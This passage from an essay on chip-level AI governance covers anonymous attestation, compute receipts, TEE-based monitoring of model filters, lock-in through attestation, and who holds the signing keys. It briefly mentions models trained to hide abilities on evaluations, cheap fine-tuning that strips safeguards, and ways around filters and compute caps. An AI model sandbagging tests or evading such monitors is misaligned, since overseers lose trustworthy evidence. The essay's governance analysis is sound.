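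Schoen thought DAA was an improvement in theory, but objected that websites would still decide whether to insist on linkable signatures. Two websites could even agree to use the same name, so that a user would have the same pseudonym on both. DAA at least makes this visible, so a privacy group could warn the public. But the user's only defence would be to stop using one of the websites.

### The Article 29 opinion

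The Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's independent advisory body on data protection, met several times with the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 and issued its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* in 2004. The Working Party welcomed DAA but noted that it was optional, because each application would choose between DAA and a privacy CA. It also said that if a service can build a profile of a user, "one can no longer talk of anonymity". By that standard, a DAA pseudonym that never changes is not anonymous. The Working Party wanted random identifiers by default and names only where a service needed them, for as short a time as possible.

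The Article 29 Working Party was sceptical about consent. On an office PC, the employer owns the TPM and the employee only uses it, so the Working Party rejected some companies' claim that individuals had a free and full choice. People at home could still buy a PC without a TPM, but the Working Party expected the TPM to become a de facto standard that people would need "to participate in the information society". Bechtold (2004), in *Article 29 Working Party Report*, quoted this passage against what he called the "opt-in myth" of trusted computing. The Working Party also doubted that the average user could understand the technology well enough to make informed choices, so it asked for protection that required no action from the user.

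The Working Party admitted that hardly anyone had yet used the specifications, so its opinion was partly a forecast. Its predictions about consent went largely untested on PCs.

### Three things an AI chip can disclose

A key in a data-centre GPU usually identifies a company's equipment, not a person. The company may still want privacy, and how much it can have depends on whether the chip is proving that it exists and is genuine, where it is, or what it computes.

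Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) was designed to prove that a chip exists and is genuine, and it is not limited to Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009), an article by two Intel engineers, includes graphics chips among the devices that might need anonymous attestation. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs instead have individual keys and certificates, so a customer who rents from a cloud company often enough could estimate the size of the company's fleet by counting the certificates.

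Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) could support a census of chips. A treaty body would announce one name for its 2027 count, and each chip would use that name to produce its own pseudonym, which would stay the same however many times the chip answered. If the body received 100,000 different pseudonyms, it would know that 100,000 genuine chips had answered, provided the issuer had admitted each chip only once. A new name in 2028 would give every chip a new pseudonym, so the body couldn't track any chip from one year to the next. The census would miss every chip whose owner kept it from answering.

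Location tracking is different, because the regulator needs to know which chip answered. Suppose two companies each declare 1,000 chips in Malaysia, and one of them secretly sends 400 to China. If no one can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip, the remaining 1,600 can answer all 2,000 pings undetected. If each chip uses one pseudonym for the day, the regulator will count 1,600 and know that 400 are missing, but not which company to investigate. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that enforcement would need a registry linking chips to owners, and ideally to locations, so that inspectors could find them. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department record where each chip is.

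A chip can identify itself without revealing its exact location. Suppose a rule requires a chip to be within 1,000 km of the landmark, and each millisecond of response time allows for 100 km of distance. A chip that could reply after 1 millisecond can wait another 9, so the regulator learns only that it is within 1,000 km.

Anonymity also suits geofencing, because a landmark can answer a ping without identifying the chip that sent it. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous pings so that the landmark's operator can't single out one company's chips by ignoring them. But they note that the operator could ignore every ping that doesn't identify its sender. Schoen's complaint about DAA applies here too, since the recipient decides how much anonymity to accept.

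For *workloads*, whether the chips must be identified depends on what the developer claims. To show that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, a developer needs attestation of the total from genuine chips, but the regulator doesn't need to know which chips they were. To show that it has trained *no* model above that threshold, the developer has to account for everything its chips have done. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can do about 10²⁵ in 30 days. If the developer's records cover only 8 × 10²⁴ and don't show that the chips were otherwise idle, the missing 2 × 10²⁴ could be part of a hidden run. The regulator must also know that there are 10,000 chips rather than 12,000, which again requires some kind of registry.

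### Proving a property without showing the work

FlexHEG's guarantee processors exchange signed counts, which are one example of what Petrie and colleagues call receipts. A receipt records which data a chip processed, how, and with what result. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to a model, only a combined receipt showing fewer than 10²⁵ operations has to leave the data centre. Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data, so a developer could later show an auditor exactly which data it used.

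Similar methods could test a model without exposing either the model or the test. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an evaluator doesn't want to hand over its questions, because the developer could train the model to hide its abilities by doing badly on them. Both could instead send encrypted copies to a protected chip, which would run the test and release only the score. Petrie and colleagues report that others have built a prototype on existing confidential-computing hardware.

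Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which keep code and data hidden from a machine's operator, could also help regulators check how a company deploys a model. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a chatbot filters out requests for help with weapons. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that the company run the filter and the model as one program inside a TEE, with every question required to pass through the filter. The regulator reviews the program, computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the TEE's attestation. If the hashes match, the regulator knows that the filter is running without having to read users' conversations. A user's app can make the same comparison before it opens an encrypted connection to the TEE. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already offer private AI services built in roughly this way, so regulators could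 use technology that customers already pay for.

The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer's key, and trust that the manufacturer hasn't certified a chip with a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But Aarne and Petrie also point out that stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

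Someone also has to understand what the program behind the hash does. Gloria Z describes a user who runs an AI assistant inside a TEE and confirms that it is running the intended code. That code sends every prompt to a language model at another company, outside the protected area, so the other company can read every prompt even though the TEE works as designed. A regulator, for its part, could mistakenly approve a program that contains a way around the filter.

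Finally, the property a chip proves may not be the one that matters. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train several models, each under the compute cap, and combine them into one system. The chips would correctly report several small runs. They think splitting up a system would limit its capabilities, but they present this as an intuition. Some questions, such as whether a model is safe, may be too vague for a chip to check. In those cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a representative of the verifier examine the records in a controlled room and leave with only what that person can remember.

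Owners have to trust the hardware too. Schoen described "super-spyware", a program that uses attestation to set up an encrypted channel to its maker. The owner can see that the program is sending something but can't read it, and the program may stop working if she blocks the channel. A company whose guarantee processor sends encrypted reports to a regulator would be in the same position unless it could check what the software puts in the reports. This is a good reason to make that software open source, as Petrie and colleagues propose.

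### Can an owner refuse?

Aarne and Petrie say that flexHEGs allow only "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". The chip's user would always know what a report was going to disclose and could refuse to provide it, for instance if the demand was illegal. They add that governments determined to watch people can already do so easily, so chips that only report would give them little extra power.

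Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG would have made refusal unnecessary. The chips would have enforced the rules themselves and reported nothing, and no authority would have known who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues abandoned this idea for two reasons. First, a chip cannot detect malicious intent, so authorities would need other information. Second, nobody could justifiably trust new hardware without inspections, which require a list of owners and locations.

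The same authors acknowledge a difficulty with the case for voluntary reports, which is that verification works only if owners are penalized for refusing. A government might block further chip sales to a company that refused, or impose sanctions on it, so owners may be forced to report even though the chip itself doesn't force them.

Schoen made this objection to Intel's opt-in policy in 2003, arguing that once owners can prove what they are running, others can penalise them for refusing to do so. Schoen quoted a white paper from 2000 in which the industry itself described a service provider checking a customer's machine before delivering any content.

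The pressure to report grows as more owners comply, because cheats make up a larger share of those who still refuse. Suppose five of 100 companies have broken a training cap, and all five refuse to report. If 45 honest companies also refuse because reporting would expose their work, a given refuser has a 10% chance of being a cheat. If better cryptography reduces the report to one harmless sentence and only one honest company still refuses, that chance rises to 83%. Better privacy therefore makes refusal look worse, even as it makes reporting less harmful to honest companies.

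Refusal is more useful against additional questions. A company might agree to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could then ask whether it stayed below half of that, and keep halving the remaining range. Each answer would disclose very little, but ten would reveal the total, which the receipts were meant to hide, to within about 10²³ operations. A company that could answer the agreed question and refuse the other ten would have real protection, as long as its chips kept running while a court considered the dispute. Aarne and Petrie's argument holds in this case, and also if an owner can show compliance another way, such as by admitting an inspector.

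Schoen's argument holds when the chip's operation or the next delivery of chips depends on the answer. Under the licensing scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe elsewhere, a company that withheld its audit evidence would lose its licence, and its chips would stop working. NVIDIA's compulsory tracking tool likewise makes reporting a condition of doing business with the company. A policy that promises owners a choice also gives them little protection if nobody has to follow it. Schoen observed that Intel's policy on owner choice was voluntary, whereas companies that licensed a copy-protection technology from Intel and its partners had to sign a binding 49-page contract.

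Even a real right to refuse may belong to the chip's owner rather than the person using it. The Working Party made this point about office PCs, and it also applies to rented chips. A cloud company that owns 10,000 GPUs can agree to report on every workload they run, and the developers who rent them can only accept this or rent elsewhere. Their privacy then depends on how little the reports contain. A legally required one-sentence statement that a run stayed under the cap exposes a developer less than a full training log that the cloud company volunteers.

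## Lock-in: using safety keys against competitors

Attestation can reveal a virus or a broken promise, but also that a customer uses a competitor's product. A company that knows this can make it expensive for the customer to leave. Lock-in occurs when a customer would prefer another product but stays because switching costs too much.

In *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used switching costs to explain why software companies might want trusted computing. Suppose an office likes a free rival as much as Microsoft Office, but would have to spend $50,000 on retraining and converting files to switch. Microsoft can charge up to about $50,000 before the office leaves. If technology raises the cost of leaving to $100,000, Microsoft can charge twice as much. Anderson concluded that a software company's value roughly equals its customers' total switching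 costs.

### Refused connections and sealed files

Trusted computing offered two ways to make switching to a competitor harder. A service could refuse machines whose attestations showed they were running a rival's software, or a program could seal its data so that no other program could open it.

Schoen's main example of a refused connection was Samba, a free program that imitates a Windows file server. Its developers studied the protocol that Microsoft's servers use and wrote their own version, so Windows PCs communicate with a Samba server as if it were Microsoft's. An office can therefore keep Windows on its desks and run something else in the server room. If Microsoft had built attestation into file sharing, this might have happened:

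1. A Windows PC connects to the office's Samba server and sends it a nonce.
2. The server's TPM signs the nonce together with PCR values that show Samba.
3. The PC looks for those values on a list of approved servers, doesn't find them and closes the connection.

Samba's developers could study the protocol and imitate every message except the one in step 2. That message must be signed with a key inside the TPM, and without owner override the TPM signs only the true values. Microsoft could therefore have excluded Samba permanently or charged its developers for approval. An office with years of files on a Windows server would also have had trouble switching, because the old server could have blocked the transfer of files to the new one.

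*`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) describes how sealed data could create lock-in if Word encrypted every document with keys that only Microsoft's products could obtain. Competition authorities might forbid anything so blatant, so Anderson also gives a subtler example. A law firm receives protected documents from 1,000 clients, and needs a signed certificate from each client to move that client's documents to another word processor. Even if 99% of the clients agree and Microsoft itself refuses nothing, the firm must keep a Microsoft system running for the files of the ten who refuse.

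### Can buyers protect themselves?

Schoen held attestation responsible for lock-in and thought sealed storage could make it worse. Unlimited Freedom replied that sealed storage was the main cause, so anyone who objected to attestation because of lock-in should object to both. Each is right about a different case. Attestation can exclude Samba without any sealed files, but the law firm's documents stay locked even if nobody ever asks for an attestation, so a remedy that deals only with attestation would not help the firm.

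Unlimited Freedom also argued that lock-in is acceptable if people know about it in advance. Holidaymakers know they will have to eat at local restaurants and consider that when choosing where to go, and software buyers can likewise consider lock-in before they buy.

Anderson quotes the economist Hal Varian on printers that accept only their maker's expensive ink cartridges. If printer makers compete hard, they cut printer prices to win customers, and buyers get back some of what they overpay for ink. But Varian added that where there is little competition, a company can use such restrictions to extend a monopoly from one market to another.

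The buyer also has to know the terms. The law firm can't work out its switching costs when it buys Word, because they depend on how its clients will mark documents. A buyer of AI chips with updatable rules has the same difficulty, because two years after the purchase the manufacturer may add a rule that favours its other products.

### Android and Play Integrity

Microsoft dropped attestation from its plans for Windows, so Schoen's forecast about Samba went untested. Something similar happened on phones. Android's code is open, and independent developers publish their own versions, such as the privacy-focused GrapheneOS. But many apps use a Google service called Play Integrity to check which system a phone is running.

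The app requests a verdict on the phone from Google. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels of verdict. The "basic" verdict means only that the app is on a physical Android device. The "device" verdict requires a locked start-up program and a manufacturer's version of the operating system that Google has certified. The "strong" verdict also requires a security update from the past year. GrapheneOS has no certification from Google, so it fails the upper two levels however secure it is.

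The consequences extend beyond games and films to cars and government documents. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), GrapheneOS users reported that Volkswagen's app no longer let them control their cars, and Volkswagen's support staff wrote that the company did not support such operating systems. The Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet also enforces Play Integrity, so a private company's certification affects who can use a government document on a phone.

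Google answers that Play Integrity blocks nobody, because developers choose how to act on the verdict. Anderson predicted this kind of defence in 2003, writing that if Disney refused to supply films to Linux machines, Microsoft could tell the antitrust authorities that the decision was Disney's. The defence is accurate but incomplete, because Google writes the list that makes the developer's choice so easy. Google also can't use this defence for its own payment app, Google Wallet, which blocks contactless payments on uncertified systems.

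Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that GrapheneOS's developers call this a "phony security check". They have a point about consistency, because a phone with Android 12 or older can get the strong verdict without any recent security update, while an up-to-date phone with GrapheneOS can't. Google may have an innocent reason for exempting older phones, since requiring updates shuts out many ordinary customers. When it introduced the requirement for newer phones in May 2025, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. But the check is hard to defend on security grounds alone when Google accepts old flaws for customers' convenience and makes no allowance for a rival system.

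A bank could check GrapheneOS without relying on Google's verdict. Android phones have a separate hardware attestation feature that any developer can use, and GrapheneOS fully supports it, according to *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026). The bank would then decide for itself which systems were secure enough. That takes more work than accepting Google's list, and a bank may not bother for a small group of customers.

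The lock-in is incomplete. Keverenge lists other contactless payment apps that work on GrapheneOS in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but options are scarce in North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live. Schoen was right that companies would use attestation to turn people away for their choice of software, though he was too pessimistic if he expected those people to have no alternatives.

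### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, Web Environment Integrity. A website could ask the browser for a statement about the device and its software, usually signed by the maker of the operating system, and use it to decide whether to trust the visitor. The stated purpose was to detect fraud and automated traffic. EFF's *WEI?* warned that some websites would block people without an "approved" browser and operating system, and that new browsers would find it harder to enter the market. Google's engineers had acknowledged the second risk.

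They had suggested a safeguard called a holdback, under which browsers would withhold the statement from a share of visits, even on approved machines. If the share were 5%, a website that turned away everyone without a statement would lose 5% of its ordinary visitors, which would give it a reason to keep serving everybody. But visitors want to reach the site, and a browser that always supplies the statement gives them less trouble. W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023) records that at a September 2023 meeting, Philipp Pfeiffenberger of Google conceded that neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain the holdback, and that users could override it.

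Google dropped the proposal that November. Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced a much narrower replacement, for video and audio inside Android apps. Public opposition therefore stopped one form of attestation before websites depended on it, which is easier than removing a check that banks already use.

The idea has partly returned in reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, an experimental Google test that uses a phone to show that a website's visitor is human. On Android, the test requires Google Play services. EFF criticised it in 2026 and expects it to make blocking independent versions of Android much easier. Google offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't use the test. As long as those remain available, a person without an approved phone loses some time but can still get in.

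### What regulators have done

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on Play Integrity's exclusion of alternative operating systems by early December 2026. GrapheneOS has threatened legal action in Europe against contractors that block it for banks and governments, and wants to talk to the US Justice Department. It also alleges that Google presses phone makers not to work with it. Google's critics find this plausible, but the claim relies on GrapheneOS's own account. One user complained to the European Commission and posted its reply under the title *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. Officials thanked the user and promised to take the information into account.

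The European Commission has acted on a related question involving Android. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology platforms, requires Google to let other companies' products work with Android's features. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* led to a decision on 16 July 2026 specifying how Google must open 11 features to competing AI services. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) objected on Google's behalf that the measures undermine Android's security. That may be true of some of the measures, but Google would have a commercial reason to say so either way.

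Changing who writes the list would not necessarily help, because a small system would still need somebody's approval. GrapheneOS urged developers to boycott Unified Attestation, a European alternative that it considered no better than Google's service, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026).

### Three ways to misuse a chip's rules

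Some of the means of lock-in already exist for AI chips. NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware and has used signed software to enforce a sales policy, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on cards meant for gamers. That a company would use such controls against competitors under a safety rule is still an inference.

A manufacturer could also use its keys to *favour its own products*. Suppose a flexHEG rule makes chips wait three months before using data from outside their cluster, to stop developers from evading a training cap. A manufacturer that also sells networking equipment could classify anything that arrives through a rival's network card as outside data. Customers with the rival's cards could then no longer train a model across many chips. The safety justification would be weak, because the guarantee processors at both ends can sign and encrypt the data themselves, whoever made the card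 between them. The manufacturer could also renew its cloud partners' operating licences within an hour and take a week to renew everyone else's. Nobody has reported either practice.

*Approved-model lists* are closer to an existing proposal. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, as one of the few routes to independent AI for countries without large data centres. Gomes wants safeguards in chips as an alternative to restricting the models, including a cap on the computing available to "unattested workloads". The cap could turn into a list of approved models, which would hurt the countries Gomes wants to help, but this is an inference.

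If a chip recognises an approved model by its hash, any change to the weights produces a new hash, and the chip no longer recognises the model as approved. A hospital that trains an open model on its local language would need new approval. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If each took one person a working day to review, reviewing them all would take about 8,000 people a year. A large company with three models to sell could get through such a process easily, and might support it for that reason.

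There is, however, a real safety argument for reviewing adapted models. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safeguards. A regulator who exempted small changes would therefore exempt the ones that matter most. This makes approved-model lists the hardest of the three cases, because an honest regulator and a self-interested company could ask for the same rule. A cap high enough to allow ordinary adaptation and use would avoid most of the damage, but it would also allow small dangerous models.

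A rule could also *throttle a chip that one country mainly uses*, without naming the country. Suppose country A has 200,000 chips, 180,000 of them of one type, and country B has a million, 20,000 of them of that type. If all the chips are equally fast and a rule halves the speed of that type, A loses 45% of its computing power and B loses 1%. The keyholder could present the rule as a precaution against a hardware flaw. This scenario is entirely inferred, although Anderson suggested in 2003 that PCs everywhere might similarly refuse files made with a pirated copy of Office that was common in China.

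### Bechtold's rule against misuse

Bechtold proposed leaving attestations truthful and having the law restrict how people use them. A service could reject a machine for security reasons, but it could not reject software about as secure as the software it accepted. AOL, for instance, could not keep Yahoo's program off its instant-messaging network merely because Yahoo was a competitor.

Bechtold noted that the consent decrees that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002 took a similar approach. By his summary, the decrees made Microsoft disclose and license the interfaces that other companies' programs needed. Microsoft could withhold the interfaces of its security and copy-protection technologies, but not simply to prevent competition.

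The weakness is that a company can invent a security reason. Bechtold admitted this and noted that the court that approved the decrees had also seen the danger. Anderson added that a cynic might expect Microsoft to start describing everything it did as security. The Digital Markets Act has a similar exception for measures that protect a system's integrity. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate*, a legal analysis of the July 2026 decision on Android, argues that the decision brings back discretionary control that the Commission had ruled out for Apple, making compliance harder to supervise.

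In the case of Play Integrity, a court could test such a reason by comparing GrapheneOS with the old, unpatched phones that pass the strong check, and asking why the less secure phones are accepted. But Bechtold's rule restricts only the service that receives an attestation. A bank could truthfully say that it relied on Google's verdict for security, and Google could say that it had refused nobody. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover both the company that decides which devices pass and the service that acts on that decision.

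### What an AI version would need

A law against misusing chip restrictions would first require *published rules* that describe what equipment must do, not who must make it. For example, a rule could require a network card to deliver signed counts unaltered, which an engineer can test, rather than require the manufacturer's card. Publication would also let anyone work out that a rule about one chip type would reduce country A's computing power by 45%. Some reasons for the rules would have to stay secret for a while, because the details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, so an independent reviewer would need to see those reasons in confidence.

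Competitors would also need *open specifications*. Samba's developers could manage with the protocol alone, but a company that makes a competing network card or guarantee processor may need a certificate too. The specification should therefore include the certification tests and identify who carries them out. Even this might not be enough. At the W3C meeting, Pfeiffenberger expected that new attesters would struggle to win adoption because they could not easily prove that they were as reliable as established ones.

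Finally, a company that fails those tests, or whose model is refused, needs a *right of appeal* to someone other than the keyholder. The appeal needs to be quick, because a new firm with enough money for nine months gains nothing from winning after a year. Letting the company carry on during the appeal would solve that problem. The risk would be small for an instant-messaging program, but a few months' use of a dangerous AI model might do harm that no later ruling could undo. A sensible compromise would let work below a set amount of computing continue and make the largest training runs wait, with a short deadline for the decision.

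Anderson pointed to an old rule of British patent law that stopped patent holders from enforcing a patent if they imposed an unlawful tying contract. He suggested that technical restrictions should similarly lose their legal protection if companies used them to increase lock-in. That penalty would suit a printer cartridge, but if a manufacturer abused a training cap, cancelling the cap's protection would harm everyone the cap was meant to protect. Fining the manufacturer would be better, as would keeping the cap and giving the signing key to someone else. In a design like Petrie's embedded off-switch, where the public key is part of the circuitry, a court could order the company to hand over the matching private key, but could never be certain that the company hadn't kept a copy.

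## One keyholder: the manufacturer or a government

A court that takes a signing key away from a manufacturer has to give it to someone else, who then has the same power. Early in the dispute over trusted computing, Anderson (2002) wrote in *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* that whoever controlled the security chips in PCs would "acquire a huge amount of power", and complained that Intel had refused to answer questions about the governance of the consortium behind the chips.

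Anderson's main example of abuse was censorship. Media players and word processors would take their security rules from a remote server, so that film and music companies could respond to new kinds of piracy. The police might then get an order against one pornographic picture of a child and use the server to make every PC it controlled search for the picture and report back. Few people would object to that, but the Scientologists, who had a record of winning injunctions against their critics, might seek the same kind of order against a document. In the 2003 version, Anderson added the example of a dictator's secret police, who could punish the author of a leaflet by deleting everything she had written on the system.

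If the company running the server is able to censor people and is within reach of a court or a police force, it can be made to do so even if it doesn't want to. PCs never got the system that Anderson described, but an AI chip with an operating licence would raise the same problem. Suppose a manufacturer issues monthly licences to enforce a training cap. A patent holder wins a judgment against a cloud company and asks the court to make the manufacturer withhold the cloud company's licences until the cloud company pays. Because the manufacturer issues the licences, it can't tell the court that it has no way to do this.

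A single keyholder can act without negotiating, and everyone knows whom to blame. How much these advantages matter depends on whether the keyholder is the chip's manufacturer, the manufacturer's home government or the government of the country where the chip runs.

### The manufacturer

The case for the manufacturer is mostly practical. Suppose someone discovers a flaw that lets intruders copy models out of a GPU's memory. The engineers who designed the GPU have its source code and can write, test and sign a repair themselves. Any other keyholder would have to get the repair from them, and then either sign it unread or leave the flaw open while examining it. Customers can also sue the manufacturer under their contracts, and it would lose business if it switched off paying customers' hardware.

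NVIDIA does not want the power to switch chips off. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its post from August 2025, points out that the company's GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, and calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. NVIDIA says the remote-wipe feature on phones, which some people had cited as a model, is different because it is optional and the user controls it.

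Much of the post is about secret controls, but an operating licence need not be secret. The manufacturer could publish the design, so buyers would know about it before they paid. The argument about single points of failure is harder to answer. A thief with the private key could license chips that ought to stop. An attacker could also stop chips without the key, by keeping the office that signs renewals out of action for longer than the licence period.

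But the same argument already applies to NVIDIA. Its GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so a malicious update with a valid signature could disable any GPU whose owner installed it. Owners can at least delay installing an update, but a licence expires whether or not they act.

A manufacturer also answers to its home government. If the US government can order an American company to refuse a renewal, a foreign customer has little reason to care whether the company or the government holds the key.

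### The manufacturer's home government

A government can justify its power over chips in ways a company cannot, because it is backed by laws, courts and elections and has better intelligence about smuggling than any manufacturer could gather. The United States also already decides who may buy advanced AI chips, and it can change those decisions quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to such chips on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later (BIS, 2026).

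Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The rule also controls chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

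An export licence covers a single transaction, while an operating licence covers every month of a chip's working life. A GPU that reached Malaysia in October 2026 still works even if officials block the next shipment. If it had needed a monthly operating licence from Washington, the same decision could have stopped it. Buyers would have good reason to worry, because US policy changes often. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling NVIDIA's H20 chip to China. In January 2026 it eased the rules for the more powerful H200, and in November it tightened them for five countries outside China.

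The formal keyholder might not make the decisions either. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. A law that gave BIS the signing key would leave open who could tell BIS when to use it.

### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government tried to answer such worries by dividing a key between two of its own agencies. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the government listen when it had legal authority for a wiretap. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government split into two components. It gave one to NIST, the standards agency, and the other to a division of the Treasury. This arrangement was called key escrow. Investigators who wanted to decrypt a call had to identify the chip and obtain its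 components from both agencies.

The split was mathematically sound. Suppose a key has only four bits, 1011. The government picks four random bits as the first component, say 0110. The second component has a 1 wherever the key and the first component differ, which gives 1101. Comparing the two components the same way restores 1011. Either component alone is a random number, so a burglar who copied all of NIST's records would be no closer to decrypting a call.

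The government approved the standard in February 1994, although nearly all the industry organisations and individuals who commented on it were opposed. The notice in the Federal Register (1994) reports comments from 22 federal organisations, 22 industry organisations and many individuals.

The rules for releasing keys gave them little comfort. *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents*, an account of a government briefing that month, reports that the Justice Department saw no need for legislation. The department instead wrote its own procedures, published in the U.S. Department of Justice's *doj_escrow_intercept.procedures (fwd)* (1994). These expressly give no substantive rights to the people whose calls the government intercepts, so a defendant could not have evidence excluded because officials broke the procedures.

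Clipper also had an engineering flaw. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the chip, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could send random blocks until one passed. About one in 65,536 (2¹⁶) would, and finding one took about 42 minutes on the hardware Blaze tested. The call was then encrypted, but investigators could not use the block to identify the chip. This flaw let the phone's own user escape the government's control, whereas NVIDIA's post mentions Clipper's flaws as openings for malicious outsiders. The designers of an AI restriction have to stop users from escaping control.

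The standard was voluntary, and few businesses adopted it. According to the briefing account, officials intended to keep export restrictions on rival encryption products partly to make them harder to sell, but this did not create a market for Clipper. The administration began to consider escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, and by late 1995 was drafting criteria for them. By 1996 Clipper had failed as a product, but the argument over escrow continued. Froomkin (1996) had to add a postscript to *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal history of the dispute, that October, and the government announced revised export rules weeks later.

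Splitting the Clipper keys between NIST and the Treasury did not win trust because both belonged to the executive branch. The split made the keys harder to steal, but a president could have given orders to both agencies. Neither agency represented the people whose calls the keys could decrypt, and neither had much reason to refuse a request from the Justice Department. Dividing an AI licence key between the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security would likewise protect against theft and against one dishonest official, but not against a government that wanted to misuse the key. Americans who distrusted Clipper could buy a different phone, while the owner of an AI chip might have no alternative if the law required the restriction.

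### China and the H20

Foreign buyers have even less reason to trust a key held by another government. At a symposium in Berlin, Anderson imagined a US president with two red buttons, one that sent missiles to China and another that turned off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. Anderson called this only a slight exaggeration.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons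 Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the summons was meant to protect Chinese users' data. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

The regulator's statement relied on what Americans had said they wanted to build and described no specific flaw, so the proposals caused trouble for NVIDIA before any of them became law. A summons is not a penalty in China, but Geopolitechs thought it might lead to a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

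Within two weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cited people familiar with the notices. Washington later approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but in November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

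Fear of a kill switch is only part of the explanation. AsiaOne attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology, which would also help Chinese chip makers. But if Washington actually held a licence key, China's suspicion would be correct, and other countries that buy American chips would have to consider the same risk.

### When the adversary owns the chip

The case for giving the home government the key rests largely on restraining hostile states, but those states are the chip owners best able to break the restriction. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compares hardware controls on AI to DRM copy protection. In both cases the maker gives someone a device and then tries to stop them from using it in certain ways. A hostile state can buy many chips, damage some in experiments and look for flaws in the firmware. It may also hack the engineers who write the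 code. Rohlf concludes that the design would have to be nearly perfect to be useful for long, and that fixing flaws would be difficult because the adversary would have the chips.

Rohlf thinks the most important question is whether the attacker has to pay again for each chip. Suppose it costs $5 million to find a software flaw that works on every chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips then costs $500 each. If the attacker has to extract a different secret from every chip, at $20,000 each, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $200 million. Petrie's off-switch, with its thousands of separate security blocks, is meant to make the attacker pay for each chip. But if all chips used one private key, the attacker would only have to pay once, to steal that key.

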